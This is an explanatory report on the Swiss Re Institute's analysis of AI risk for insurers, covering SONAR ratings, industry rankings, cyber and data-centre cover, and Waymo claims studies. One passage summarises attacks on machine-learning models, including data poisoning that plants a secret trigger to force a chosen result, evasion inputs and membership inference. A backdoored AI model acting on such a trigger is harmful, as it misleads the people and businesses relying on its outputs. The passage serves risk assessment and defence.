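# The Swiss Re Institute on AI risk, liability and insurability

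## What is the Swiss Re Institute, and how have its SONAR reports treated AI?

The Swiss Re Institute is the research arm of Swiss Re, a reinsurance company based in Zurich. It publishes studies of the world economy, insurance markets and new risks. Swiss Re's work on new risks has included artificial intelligence for about a decade. The subject matters to Swiss Re because when an AI system causes harm, an insurer has often agreed to bear the cost under a policy that does not mention AI.

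### Reinsurance and the institute's place in it

Reinsurance is insurance that insurers buy so that one bad year of claims for fires, car crashes or lawsuits does not ruin them. Some contracts require the reinsurer to pay a fixed share of every claim, while others require it to pay only the part of a loss above an agreed amount. Reinsurers take on risk from many insurers, and very large losses tend to reach them.

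To price a risk, an insurer needs to know its frequency (how often losses occur) and its severity (how large each one is). If 1,000 firms each have a 2% chance a year of a loss averaging $50,000, the insurer should expect 20 claims and $1 million in payments a year, or $1,000 per policy before expenses and profit. If the losses are independent, the yearly number of claims will seldom fall outside the range from 10 to 30. But if all 1,000 firms run the same AI model, and losses occur only when the model fails, on average once in 50 years, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $50 million when the model fails. The expected cost is still $1 million a year. Insurers use the term accumulation for losses on many policies from one cause.

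Computing already depends heavily on a few companies. Three of them controlled 70% of the world's cloud infrastructure in 2024, according to Beinsure's *Global Risks Grow More Connected Across Finance, AI & Infrastructure* (2026), which describes a study by the institute and the London School of Economics. The researchers concluded that how fast a shock spreads and where exposures are concentrated may affect the final damage more than the shock's initial size.

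Insurers also sort their business into lines, such as property, life and health, or casualty, which is largely liability insurance. It can be hard to tell which line an AI-related loss belongs to. If a surgical robot injures a patient, the claim may fall under the manufacturer's product liability policy or the surgeon's malpractice cover, and if a hacker caused the fault, a cyber policy may also apply.

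Reinsurers fund research because past claims are a poor guide to a technology with little claims history. Swiss Re (2016) made this point about emerging risks in general, warning that historical data alone could not measure future exposure. Swiss Re has published *sigma*, a series of studies on economics and insurance markets, since 1968, but it only brought its research together under the Swiss Re Institute name in the late 2010s. The institute publishes *sigma*, the shorter *sigma insights*, the SONAR reports on emerging risks, and separate studies on subjects such as cyber insurance and the effect of AI on different industries. Its head, Jérôme Haegeli, is also Swiss Re's group chief economist.

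Swiss Re sells cover for many of the risks the institute describes. In July 2026 the institute announced, in Swiss Re's *USD 750 billion AI investment boom and geopolitical fragmentation reshape insurance landscape*, that AI investment was driving new demand for insurance. That September the company presented AI infrastructure as an opportunity. Insurancebiz, in *Swiss Re sees growing protection needs as risks become more complex*, reported a projection that cumulative investment in data centres would exceed $6 trillion by 2030, and an institute estimate of the resulting premiums. Frank (2026), in *Swiss Re sieht KI-Rechenzentren als grosse Chance für Versicherer*, reported the company's view that AI, data centres and the energy transition could bring insurers billions.

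This interest gives Swiss Re reason to judge risks accurately, because an insurer loses customers if it exaggerates a risk and charges too much, and loses money on claims if it underrates the risk and charges too little. But Swiss Re publishes only some of its thinking, and what it publishes probably favours risks for which somebody might buy cover.

### How SONAR works

SONAR stands for "Systematic Observation of Notions Associated with Risk". It refers to both an internal procedure and the reports Swiss Re has based on it since 2013, according to Swiss Re's *SONAR* page. The procedure is part of the group's risk management, and the institute publishes the reports.

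The SONAR process starts when Swiss Re's underwriters (who decide which risks to accept and on what terms), client managers and risk experts post "early signals" on an internal platform, where colleagues discuss and review them. Specialists in emerging risk then group related signals, assess what each group could do to the business, and choose some for closer study. Swiss Re acknowledges in *Our SONAR framework*, a description from around 2018, that it cannot know in advance which signals will grow into real risks, so it scans widely before concentrating on those with the greatest potential impact.

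SONAR reports also use input from outside Swiss Re. The 2014 edition drew on the Emerging Risk Initiative of the CRO Forum, a group of insurers' chief risk officers, as Insurance Journal reported at the time. For the 2025 edition, Swiss Re (2025) combined monitoring tools and in-house vetting with advice from external scientists, clients and other companies in the industry.

Each selected theme gets a rating for potential impact (high, medium or low), a time horizon, and a list of the lines of business it would affect. In 2016 the horizons were under and over three years. The 2025 edition has short-term and medium-term risks, and scores most themes from 0 to 4 for each line of business.

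A "high" rating expresses the specialists' judgement of how much a risk could matter to insurers, not a probability. Patrick Raaflaub, then group chief risk officer, wrote in the foreword to the 2016 edition that many of the topics might never become significant risks, and he told readers not to treat the report as a forecast. FAnews quoted him making the same point about the 2018 edition. This modesty is fair, but without probabilities, nobody can score the ratings against what happened.

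The ratings can also be inconsistent. The executive summary of the 2025 edition lists deepfakes (convincing fake images, recordings or documents) among exposures with "potentially lower impact" that are likely to mature later, but the table on the next page rates them as high-impact and short-term.

Swiss Re repeats a theme from an earlier SONAR report only if it sees a significant development, so an edition with little about AI does not mean that the company has stopped worrying about it.

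### AI in the editions from 2016 to 2024

In its 2016 SONAR report, under the heading "The future of work", Swiss Re considered the possibility that AI and robots would displace white-collar as well as manual workers. It worried that insurers would lose business, since people without an income cannot buy insurance and employers with fewer staff need less liability cover. Swiss Re gave the theme a medium rating and a horizon of more than three years.

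The 2017 SONAR report included an entry called "Blame your robot" on how AI might change the rules on who is liable for harm, according to *Focus*, a later Swiss Re case study on algorithmic decisions. Insurance Journal listed AI legislation among the longer-term risks. It was not one of the six themes with the highest potential impact that year, though the accumulation of risk in cloud services was.

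In its 2018 entry, *Algorithms are only human too*, Swiss Re pointed out that algorithms trained on human decisions can reproduce human prejudice, and that even experts may be unable to reconstruct how an algorithm reached its result. A doctor, for example, remains responsible for a wrong diagnosis even when he or she cannot judge whether the AI device behind it is reliable. Swiss Re also warned that an underwriter who relies on an opaque pricing tool may reinforce its biases, and that feedback loops can amplify a false input until it produces losses.

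Shorter treatments of AI in healthcare (2019), deepfakes (2020) and chatbots (2021) followed. Then, in 2023, an AI entry was one of only two themes with a high rating. Swiss Re's *AI getting hacked* describes three kinds of attack on machine-learning systems:

- **Poisoning.** An attacker corrupts the training data or a ready-made model so that a secret trigger produces a chosen result, such as an exceptionally good credit score.
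- **Evasion.** An attacker crafts an input that misleads the model but that people hardly notice. A sticker on a car, for instance, could make an automated claims tool misjudge the damage.
- **Membership inference.** By sending a model a series of targeted queries, an attacker works out what confidential data its developers used to train it.

The consequences would extend well beyond cyber insurance. Swiss Re expected more fraud, as well as claims under professional indemnity policies, which cover firms against the cost of mistakes in their work. A manipulated model that crashed a car or misdiagnosed a patient could also lead to claims under casualty or health policies. Swiss Re proposed ordinary remedies: strict access controls, limits on use, trusted data, and keeping a model off the internet where possible. The entry lists ways losses could arise but doesn't estimate how often they do.

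AI was again one of two high-impact themes in the 2024 SONAR report, the twelfth by Carrier Management's (2024) count. This time the concern was "silent" AI, meaning losses that existing policies neither expressly include nor exclude.

### The 2025 edition

Swiss Re does not seem to have published a 2026 edition. In June 2026, its website still presented the 2025 report, released a year earlier, as the latest. That report's ratings are therefore the current ones, although the editors finalized the text on 12 May 2025 and AI has changed a good deal since.

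The 2025 SONAR report gives AI no entry of its own among its eight emerging risks, but discusses it in several of them. Most of the report's argument for a "structural" risk, Swiss Re's term for one that already shapes insurance markets, is also about AI. In the two previous years, AI was still classed as an emerging risk.

| Theme in SONAR 2025 | Type | Impact | Lines most affected |
|---|---|---|---|
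| Digital technology | Structural | High | Liability |
| Deepfakes and disinformation | Emerging, short-term | High | Specialty (including cyber), casualty, insurers' operations |
| New technologies in healthcare | Emerging, short-term | Medium | Specialty, casualty, life and health |
| Workforce and skill shortages | Emerging, medium-term | Medium | Life and health, casualty |

Incidents and lawsuits are the basis for calling digital technology "mostly a liability insurance story". Using a public database, Swiss Re found that reported AI incidents rose by more than 60% from 2023 to 2024, and that about a third of them came from failures of AI systems. Malicious use grew from 16% of cases in 2020 to 51% in 2024, while unfairness and discrimination fell from half to 13%. Plaintiffs have sued over the use of copyrighted material and over defamatory statements by chatbots.

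Litigation can increase the size of AI claims. Swiss Re attributes 57% of the growth in American liability claims over the past decade to "social inflation", its term for rising claims costs that economic factors do not explain. It expects AI lawsuits to add to the trend. In Europe, a new Product Liability Directive makes mass litigation easier by changing the burden of proof in complex digital and AI cases.

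The legal half of this argument is stronger. A count of reported incidents rises when AI does more harm, but also when more people use AI or journalists cover it more, and Swiss Re does not adjust the count for the amount of use. The count also doesn't measure how much money each incident cost. The chart of the changing mix is labelled "total losses", but it draws on databases of incidents and lawsuits, so it cannot show how financial losses were distributed. An underwriter could not set a premium from these figures. Swiss Re itself says insurers are at an early stage of developing products for such risks, with no settled wording for what policies cover and exclude.

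Deepfakes are a more immediate problem, because insurers are among the victims. A claimant can add damage to a photograph of a car, or alter an invoice or a medical record. British insurers report a rapid rise in such fakes, mostly in low-value claims, which insurers are perhaps least likely to inspect in person. Impostors use the same tools to telephone a company in an executive's voice, or to apply for IT jobs under a stolen identity and get inside its systems. These losses fall on cyber policies.

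Liability insurers could also face claims from people harmed by deepfakes. A New Hampshire law allows victims to sue, and Swiss Re thinks such suits could lead to claims on general liability and even homeowners' policies. Insurers that buy detection software will probably recover the cost through premiums, so honest customers would pay part of it.

The amount of money at stake is much less clear. Swiss Re cites a survey in which 92% of companies had lost money to deepfakes, 10% of them more than $1 million, but the survey came from Regula, a firm that sells identity-verification tools. Insurers' reports about their own claims are better evidence, and they point to many small frauds.

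AI in healthcare could both help and hurt insurers, which may explain the medium rating. AI that spots illness early could reduce health insurance claims, and electronic records could help insurers price policies more accurately. But a biased or faulty system may recommend the wrong treatment. The patient's lawyers must then work out whether the doctor, the software developer or the manufacturer was at fault, and Swiss Re expects disputes among the three. Doctors who see less of their patients may also miss things and face malpractice claims.

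The entry on the workforce is about a shortage of skilled workers, whereas in 2016 Swiss Re worried that workers would lose their jobs to machines and stop buying insurance. Experienced staff are retiring from hospitals, chemical plants and mines. Automation can fill some of the gaps, but it may leave nobody with the skill to notice when the system goes wrong. Swiss Re warns that insurers could also run short of experienced people later, and make more errors as a result, if they automate the entry-level jobs in which claims adjusters and underwriters learn their trade.

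## Where does the institute expect AI to cause losses and change the insurance business?

The SONAR ratings sort AI risks by line of business, so they do not help an underwriter compare the AI risk of a hospital with that of a power company. The Swiss Re Institute's *Tech-tonic shifts* (2024) attempts that comparison, ranking ten industries by AI risk for 2024–25 and forecasting the ranking for 2032–34. The institute finished the text in April 2024, so even the near-term ranking is now an old forecast.

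### Which industries face the most AI risk?

The researchers sorted AI risks into six categories:

- **Bias.** A system treats some group of people unfairly.
- **Cyber.** Criminals attack an AI system, or use one as a weapon.
- **Performance.** A system fails to reach the accuracy or output expected of it.
- **Ethics, accountability and transparency.** A decision breaches ethical standards, or nobody can explain it.
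- **Intellectual property.** Training data or output infringes somebody's rights.
- **Privacy.** A system exposes personal data.

They left out legal and regulatory risk and people's overdependence on AI, which they considered unpredictable and less relevant to insurance.

The researchers gave each industry one score for probability and another for severity. For probability, they used 13,398 incidents from 2014 onwards in the AI Incidents Monitor, the OECD's database of news reports. For severity, they considered five kinds of loss: physical injury, property damage, cyber incidents, reputational damage, and business interruption or other economic losses. They weighted each kind by its share of the losses that American non-life insurers incurred in 2022, sometimes using rough proxies, such as liability losses for reputational damage.

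The researchers based the ranking for the 2030s on 41,742 AI patents granted between January 2022 and March 2024, because news reports cannot cover those future years. They used text-processing software to identify each patent's industry and the risks it raised.

| Industry | Probability rank, 2024–25 | Severity rank, 2024–25 | Overall rank, 2024–25 | Overall rank, 2032–34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
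| IT services | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Energy and utilities | 9 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Health and pharma | 6 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Other services | 4 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| Mobility and transport | 5 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Finance and insurance | 7 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Government and education | 2 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Manufacturing | 8 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Media and communications | 3 | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| Agriculture and food | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 |

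The researchers put each industry's two scores on a common scale and rank the industries by the average. If they averaged the ranks instead, IT services would still come first, with an average of 3, but energy would fall from second to a tie for fourth with government and education, with an average of 5. Energy does better on scores because they reflect how far apart the industries are. IT accounts for 55% of the total probability score, and the other nine industries share the rest, so ranking second for probability instead of ninth probably adds little to an industry's overall score. Energy's high severity score more than makes up for the difference.

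The institute expects health and pharma to rank first among industries for AI risk by 2032–34, because many steps in medical care could use AI and mistakes can injure people. It expects self-driving vehicles to move mobility up to second, and IT to fall to fourth as other industries catch up in their use of AI. Intellectual property was the most severe risk category in 2024, when publishers and artists were suing AI companies over training data. The institute expects performance risk to overtake it once AI runs vehicles, factories and customer service.

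The reasoning about hospitals and power grids is more convincing than the exact ranking of the industries. A patent shows that somebody has invented a use for AI, but not that anyone will adopt the invention or that it will go wrong. Industries also differ in how much they patent. "Other services", which includes shops, hotels, estate agents and lawyers, drops from fourth to tenth, the largest move in the table, and the institute doesn't explain why. Law firms and hotels patent very little, so the drop probably comes from the data rather than an expected improvement in their AI.

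The severity weights have a different weakness, since they use American losses to represent losses worldwide. Medical treatment and lawsuits are unusually expensive in the United States, so the weights may exaggerate injury and liability losses elsewhere.

Crime is the biggest gap in the Swiss Re Institute's risk scores. The institute acknowledges that its patent data omit illegal activity and that it had few past attacks on AI systems to learn from, so the true cyber risk could be significantly higher than its scores indicate. The scores do look too low. Cyber severity falls in six of the ten industries between the two periods, and in IT services it drops from 6.3 to 1.8. It is hard to see why attacks on software companies would become so much milder, especially since the 2025 SONAR report's incident data show malicious use growing.

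The institute's headline result that cyber incidents could increase severity in energy tenfold needs careful reading. The relevant score rises from 0.2 to 2.8 but remains the lowest of energy's six, and energy's overall severity rank falls from first to fifth.

The period covered by the near-term ranking has ended, but insurers have little data to check the ranking against. In January 2026 the institute still described data on AI losses as very limited.

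### Cyber insurance

Insurers know more about cyber attacks, having sold cover against them for years. The institute's first report, *sigma* 1/2017, was about them and appeared on 1 March 2017, the day the institute officially launched (Marktpuls, 2017). Swiss Re's *Cyber* (2017), a summary of the study, described businesses of all sizes as generally ill-prepared. Cover was still modest. The study also suggested that the worst events, such as widespread disruption of critical infrastructure, might cost more than private insurers could absorb. Governments might then have to back the market, it suggested, as reported in Intelligent Insurer's *Cyber risk needs government as insurer of last resort*.

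The institute estimated that cyber insurance premiums tripled in five years to $13 billion in 2022, growing roughly 25% a year. Growth has since slowed to about 5% a year. The latest estimates come from Swiss Re's reinsurance business rather than the institute. *Building a sustainable cyber market in the AI era* (2026) estimates premiums of $16.4 billion for 2026, and Insurance Edge's *New Report From Swiss Re Looks at Cyber & AI* (2026) reports Swiss Re's estimate for 2027 as $17.1 billion.

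Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Insurance at a Crossroads* (2026) summarises Swiss Re's view that AI worsens familiar cyber risks rather than creating a new class of loss. Attackers use AI to find software weaknesses faster, automate attacks and write more convincing phishing messages, while defenders use it to detect and respond to intrusions. Many cyber policies define "computer system" broadly enough to include an AI model, so they may already cover AI incidents. Claims for such incidents remain limited for now.

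"Familiar" risks can still become much more expensive if they happen more often, but cyber cover has been getting cheaper. Rates fell by about 13% in 2025 and 5% in 2026, the fourth annual fall in a row, because insurers were offering more cover than customers wanted to buy. If premiums rose by 5% in 2026 while the price of a given amount of cover fell by 5%, insurers took on about 10% more exposure that year. Competition among insurers seems to have affected prices more than any change AI has made to the risk.

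Many companies have no cyber insurance. Swiss Re estimates that 5–10% of the smallest businesses buy it, compared with 10–20% of other small and medium-sized businesses, 40–50% of mid-sized companies and 60–70% of large ones. These figures don't show what share of cyber losses goes uninsured, which also depends on how much cover each buyer has. Large American companies buy about $120 million of cover on average, and Swiss Re's claims database contains an average of ten losses a year above that amount. Swiss Re suggests that some large companies may need to double their limits, according to Risk & Insurance. It would earn money from the extra cover, but ten losses a year is a fair reason to consider it.

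The institute returned to extreme cyber losses in September 2026, in the study with the London School of Economics that also covered cloud concentration. The researchers used a language model to classify the risks that 91 large American companies disclosed in their annual filings. According to Hinton (2026), in *Swiss Re: Extreme Cyber Accumulation Is Too Big For Private Capital*, 69% of the companies listed AI and new technology as a risk in 2026, up from 40% in 2019. The number of links that companies drew between different risks rose by 24%. Companies have legal reasons to disclose any risk they can think of, so the filings are better evidence of what worries executives than of what will happen. The study concluded, much as the institute had in 2017, that the very largest cyber losses exceed what the private sector can carry.

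### Data centres

Much of the institute's AI research in 2026 concerns data centres. A single data centre can cost more than $20 billion to build, according to the Swiss Re Institute's *Insuring AI* (2026), and its value can double once the owner installs graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models. In September, the institute's *Time to build* (2026) reported that some campuses reach $50 billion.

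Many data centres are in places exposed to natural hazards. Developers want cheap land and electricity, which in the United States are often found in storm-prone areas. The institute compared data on existing and planned centres with Swiss Re's maps of natural hazards. More than a quarter of American capacity may be in places with at least three days of large hail a year, and about 40% in areas with similarly frequent tornadoes. Data centres have wide, nearly flat roofs with many openings for pipes and cables, and their equipment is sensitive to damp. The percentages are uncertain because some of the planned centres may never be built.

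Fire has been the most expensive hazard in older data centres. In a 15-year study by the property insurer FM, fires made up 10.9% of losses by number but 42.3% by cost. Operators now put lithium-ion batteries inside server racks, adding a possible source of fire that older designs did not have. They also cool chips with liquid, which can leak.

Insurers usually estimate a site's probable maximum loss (the largest loss they consider realistic) by assuming that an accident such as a fire will damage one building or part of one. But a tornado can hit a whole campus. Owners sometimes insure the building, the computers and the power plant under separate programmes, which makes an insurer's total exposure harder to see. If an insurer takes a $50 million share of each, it may record three risks of $50 million, but one tornado could cost it $150 million. A storm over a cluster of campuses, such as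 those in Texas or Virginia, could combine losses in the same way on a larger scale.

Losses can also spread without any physical connection between the victims. A failure of the electricity grid, a cloud service or an AI provider could stop work at thousands of companies. Contingent business interruption insurance pays when damage at a supplier or customer halts the policyholder's business, but the Swiss Re Institute reports that insurers currently offer little of this cover. If a large AI provider failed for several days, its customers would probably bear much of the cost.

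No insurer can cover a $50 billion campus alone, and even the realistic loss may be too much for one company. Some campuses need limits above $10 billion. Brokers divide the cover into layers. The owner pays the first part of any loss, a group of insurers pays the next part up to a set amount, and other groups cover the layers above. Each insurer takes a fixed percentage of its layer, and many then buy reinsurance for their share. The institute believes that private insurers can cover data centres this way without government help. Lenders are less comfortable because they want cover for the full construction cost, while insurers plan around the probable maximum loss. In some recent projects, Meta, Google and Nvidia have provided guarantees to cover the difference.

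The institute expects AI data centres to generate $91 billion in insurance premiums between 2026 and 2030, with a range from $80 billion to $105 billion depending on how much companies invest. The broker Aon projects $85 billion for the same years. Howden, another broker, used a more conservative method and projects only $26 billion for 2024 to 2030, so the institute's range probably understates the uncertainty.

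More than half of the $91 billion is property insurance and about $10 billion is liability, although the 2025 SONAR report expected most of the losses from digital technology to fall under liability. The estimate leaves out cyber insurance, which tenants mostly buy themselves. The data-centre forecasts are about construction and weather, and hail damage costs the same whether or not the servers run AI. The forecasts are therefore a poor guide to the cost of AI's mistakes.

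### Will insurers sell more cover?

The institute doubts that the growth in demand will last. In *AI adoption is reshaping the risk landscape* (January 2026), it forecast that AI would first increase demand for insurance and later shift it from some industries to others. Gallin (2026) quotes the argument at length in *AI-driven disruption to reallocate rather than increase insurance demand*. New data centres and power lines need cover now, but the institute expects AI to create "loser" industries over time, which will need fewer buildings, machines and workers. Companies in those industries would have less property to insure and fewer employees who might get hurt. Swiss Re had a similar worry about automation in 2016.

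This forecast is compatible with the $91 billion estimate, which stops in 2030. The institute has estimated the gain, but it hasn't named the losing industries or estimated how much premium insurers will lose from them, so its claim that the gain and loss will roughly cancel out is a judgement.

In July 2026 the institute forecast that non-life premiums would grow by only 0.6% that year after inflation, compared with a long-term average of 3.6%. Swiss Re blamed falling prices and a weaker world economy. AI investment was helping to support the economy, which is itself a risk. The January paper estimated that a lasting 20% fall in American share valuations would wipe out at least $10 trillion of household wealth and reduce US demand by one to two percentage points. Insurers would then have fewer construction projects to cover.

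The institute also does not expect insurers to keep much of the money that AI saves them. If every insurer cut the cost of running a policy from $30 to $25, one could keep the $5 as profit, but a rival could win its customers by charging $5 less, and customers would soon get most of the saving. The institute thinks this competition will leave insurers earning little more than their cost of capital, the return that investors demand. AI could still give an insurer an advantage if it helped the insurer choose better risks than its rivals, at least until they copied it.

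### AI inside insurance companies

Swiss Re published an article on generative AI in insurance in March 2024. The next month it launched Life Guide Scout, a generative AI assistant to help underwriters work faster and more accurately. By June 2026, Swiss Re was describing how it used AI to make contract wording clearer.

Insurers use AI widely. The January 2026 paper found that property and casualty insurers use it mostly in underwriting and claims, while life and health insurers use it more for sales, operations and customer chatbots. Asia Insurance Post reports an estimate that insurers spent 3–8% of their IT budgets on AI in 2025. Fewer than 5% of the insurers the institute examined had disclosed any financial effect. Global Reinsurance describes the sample as 187 reported uses of AI, but Asia Insurance Post describes it as 187 large insurers, so it is unclear how many companies that 5%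 represents. Some insurers may have saved money without reporting it separately.

The institute expects insurers to use AI to assist their staff and sees little sign of large job losses in the near term. It also wants strong governance, transparency and human judgement, which would address Swiss Re's 2018 concern about opaque pricing tools. In (Re)in Asia's *AI data centres pose new accumulation risks but offer business opportunities* (2025), Andrea Scascighini, Swiss Re's chief underwriting officer for casualty reinsurance, insisted that underwriters would remain accountable for their decisions. In Insurance Business' *Swiss Re maps London Market's AI, cyber and nat-cat outlook*, a Swiss Re executive also argued for keeping humans involved.

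These are sensible principles, but accountability doesn't make an opaque model easier to check. An underwriter who cannot tell why a system recommended a price can only accept it or work out the price again, which uses up the time the system was supposed to save.

Insurers also depend on the same few technology companies as their customers do. Swiss Re, for example, built Life Guide Scout with Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. A failure at such a provider could interrupt an insurer's work just as its customers began to file claims.

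## What did the Swiss Re and Waymo studies find about driverless cars?

Driverless cars are one of the few uses of AI for which insurers already have claims data. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, runs taxis in several American cities with nobody in the driver's seat. Swiss Re and Waymo began a research partnership in 2022, according to Waymo (2023). They have published two studies comparing Waymo's insurance claims with those of human drivers. Neither study is the Swiss Re Institute's work, and Swiss Re's authors on the first worked in its Reinsurance Solutions business.

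### Why compare insurance claims?

Researchers usually take crash rates from police reports, but drivers do not report every crash. According to federal research cited in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), more than half of American crashes in 2019 went unreported, including about a third of those with injuries. Until June 2025, federal rules made companies report almost any physical contact involving a driverless car. A scraped bumper would therefore appear in Waymo's crash data but seldom in the data for human drivers.

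Liability claims offer a more even standard. After a crash, the person who suffered the loss asks the responsible party's insurer for money, and a claims adjuster decides how much of the blame each side bears. American motor policies separate two kinds of claim:

- **Property damage.** The policyholder damaged somebody else's vehicle or other property.
- **Bodily injury.** The policyholder injured somebody, who now has medical or other expenses.

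One crash can lead to both a property damage claim and a bodily injury claim. The Swiss Re and Waymo researchers counted a claim only if the insurer had paid it or probably would. If another driver runs into the back of a stationary Waymo car, the crash normally doesn't count.

Liability claims data suit a liability insurer, but they omit crashes that other people caused, even if a better driver could have avoided them, and damage too small for anyone to claim. A bruised neck also counts the same as a permanent disability. People may be more willing to claim against a rich company than against a neighbour, but Waymo's recordings may help it defeat claims that an ordinary driver's insurer would have paid.

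### The first 3.8 million miles

*Comparative Safety Performance of Autonomous- and Human Drivers* (Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, 2023) studied Waymo's claims in San Francisco and Phoenix from January 2018 to August 2023. Waymo had no bodily injury claims in 3,868,506 miles without anyone behind the wheel, compared with a human baseline of 1.11 claims per million miles.

| Who was driving the Waymo car | Million miles | Injury claims per million miles (human baseline) | Property damage claims per million miles (human baseline) |
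|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 3.9 | 0.00 (1.11) | 0.78 (3.26) |
| Software, with a trained person supervising | 35.2 | 0.09 (1.09) | 0.17 (3.17) |
| A trained person alone | 14.4 | 0.55 (1.01) | 2.22 (3.34) |

The baseline came from Swiss Re's records for 2016 to 2021, with more than 600,000 claims over 125 billion miles. The researchers matched the location by using cars registered in the zip codes where Waymo operated. They calculated a rate for each city and weighted the two by how much Waymo drove in each, so the baseline varies a little from row to row.

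Insurers record how long they have covered a car but not how far it has travelled, so the researchers had to estimate mileage from government traffic counts and vehicle registrations. The claim rate depends on this estimate. For example, if 1,000 cars produce 13 injury claims in a year, the rate is 1.08 claims per million miles at 12,000 miles per car, but 1.30 at 10,000 miles per car.

At the baseline rate, human drivers would have had about 4.3 injury claims over the distance Waymo drove. If claims occur independently and at a steady average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of seeing none when you expect *m* is e^(−*m*). With *m* at 4.3, Waymo would have had about a 1.4% chance of having no claims by luck if its true rate were the same as the human baseline.

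The same formula gives a one-sided 95% upper limit for Waymo's true claim rate. If the expected number of claims were three, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none, and three claims over 3.87 million miles is about 0.77 per million miles. Di Lillo and colleagues give a limit of 0.95 because they use a two-sided interval, which leaves 2.5% at each end.

The simple calculation treats the baseline as exact. Di Lillo and colleagues allow for random variation in the human claims, which is tiny in such a large sample, but not for errors in the estimated mileage. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) points out that this estimate may be inaccurate. If the insured drivers really travelled about 17% further than estimated, the baseline would fall to 0.95 and the injury result would no longer be statistically significant. The researchers had two mileage estimates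 and chose the one that gave the lower human claim rate, which made the comparison less favourable to Waymo.

Waymo had three property damage claims, where human drivers would have had 12 or 13. Its claim rate was 76% lower, but the confidence interval for that reduction runs from about 30% to 95%.

The bottom row of the table shows that when Waymo's trained staff drove the cars themselves, they had 34% fewer property damage claims than the public. Careful professional driving can therefore achieve some of the reduction in claims seen with the driverless cars. The confidence intervals for the driverless cars and for Waymo's staff overlap, so the driverless miles alone are not enough to establish that the software drove better than the staff. The estimates from the supervised miles are much more precise, but a person could take over during those miles when something went wrong.

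### The follow-up at 25.3 million miles

The next study, *Do autonomous vehicles outperform latest-generation human-driven vehicles?* (2024), covered 25.3 million driverless miles and added Los Angeles and Austin. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the study found property damage claims 88% below the human baseline and bodily injury claims 92% below it, and that both differences were statistically significant.

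If the baselines were close to those of 2023, human drivers would have had roughly 82 property damage claims and 28 injury claims over 25.3 million miles. The percentages then imply nine or ten property damage claims and about two injury claims for Waymo. Two injury claims over that distance are compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.29 per million miles, which is a quarter of the human rate. Even then, the human mileage estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of nearly four to erase the difference.

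To address the objection that Waymo's cars are newer than most, the researchers in the follow-up also used a baseline of 2018–2021 models with driver-assistance features such as automatic emergency braking and lane keeping. Waymo (2024) reports 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than this baseline.

Comparing the two sets of percentages suggests that the newer human-driven cars had about 14% fewer property damage claims and 20% fewer injury claims than the average car. Some of that improvement may come from who buys new cars, but even if driver assistance accounts for all of it, it closes only a small part of the gap between the average car and Waymo's.

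Swiss Re and Waymo do not seem to have published a newer claims comparison. Waymo passed 200 million driverless miles in February 2026, nearly eight times the distance covered in the follow-up study, so an update could be far more precise.

### What could be wrong with the results?

Waymo had an interest in the outcome. Three of the first paper's six authors worked there, the company supplied its own claims and mileage data, and it published the follow-up. Swiss Re also had an interest. In the 2023 announcement, Luigi Di Lillo of Swiss Re said that insurers could help spur wide adoption of the technology. Outsiders cannot repeat the analysis without both companies' claims data.

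Late claims were a serious problem for the first study. The researchers stopped counting claims on 1 August 2023, the same day they stopped counting miles, so people hurt that summer had little time to file. Di Lillo and colleagues reply that Waymo learns of collisions quickly, which makes claims months later less likely. That addresses crashes nobody noticed, but not injured people who wait to claim. A single late injury claim would have raised the upper limit of Waymo's rate to 1.44 per million miles, above the human baseline. A few extra claims would barely change the conclusion of the follow-up study.

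Waymo's cars largely stayed off freeways, while the human data included them. Freeways tend to have fewer crashes per mile, so including them probably lowered the human crash rate and made the comparison harder for Waymo. Swiss Re also knew where each car was registered but not where it crashed. Di Lillo and colleagues expected both effects to be negligible, because most claims arise close to home.

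The studies did not adjust for weather or time of day. San Francisco and Phoenix have little snow, so the results don't show how the cars would perform in a Chicago winter. When a fleet moves to a new city, actuaries have a standard method called credibility weighting. They blend the fleet's own record with a broader estimate and give the record more weight as the miles accumulate. If a fleet had no claims in its first months in a new city, an actuary might give that record a weight of 20% and give the other 80% to a prior estimate of one claim per million miles. The fleet's premium would then be based on 0.8 expected claims per million miles.

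Di Lillo and colleagues pooled more than five years of driving as if one unchanging driver had done it all, although Waymo changed its software during that time. The pooled average may therefore understate how well the current version drives, or hide a fault introduced by the latest update.

### An independent check

The best outside evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American motor insurers fund. Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS used federal crash reports instead of claims. Their sample had 736 crashes and included several companies' vehicles. They removed duplicates, read the description of each incident, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They found that a reasonable person would have, or might have, reported about 22% of the crashes.

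Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million miles, excluding freeways. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, and its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower. The human rate doesn't weight cities by how much Waymo drove in each, but correcting for this only changes the 68% to about 67%.

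The cities differed a good deal:

| City | Waymo driverless miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo's crash rate compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3% higher |

Two crashes in Austin are too few to support a conclusion. The gap between Phoenix and San Francisco matters more, though the method may account for some of it. Arizona's threshold for reporting a crash to the police was $300 of damage, compared with $1,000 in California, so the figures for human drivers in Phoenix probably include more minor crashes. The San Francisco figures cover Oakland and other surrounding areas, where driving may be easier than in the dense city where Waymo operated. An insurer pricing a fleet in one city would not see these differences in a national average.

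The IIHS study has some ties to Waymo. It relies on the company's published mileage, and two of its authors had earlier worked with Di Lillo and Waymo researchers to write a checklist for such comparisons. But it uses different crash data and a different method, and its result points the same way. IIHS president David Harkey concluded in the organisation's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

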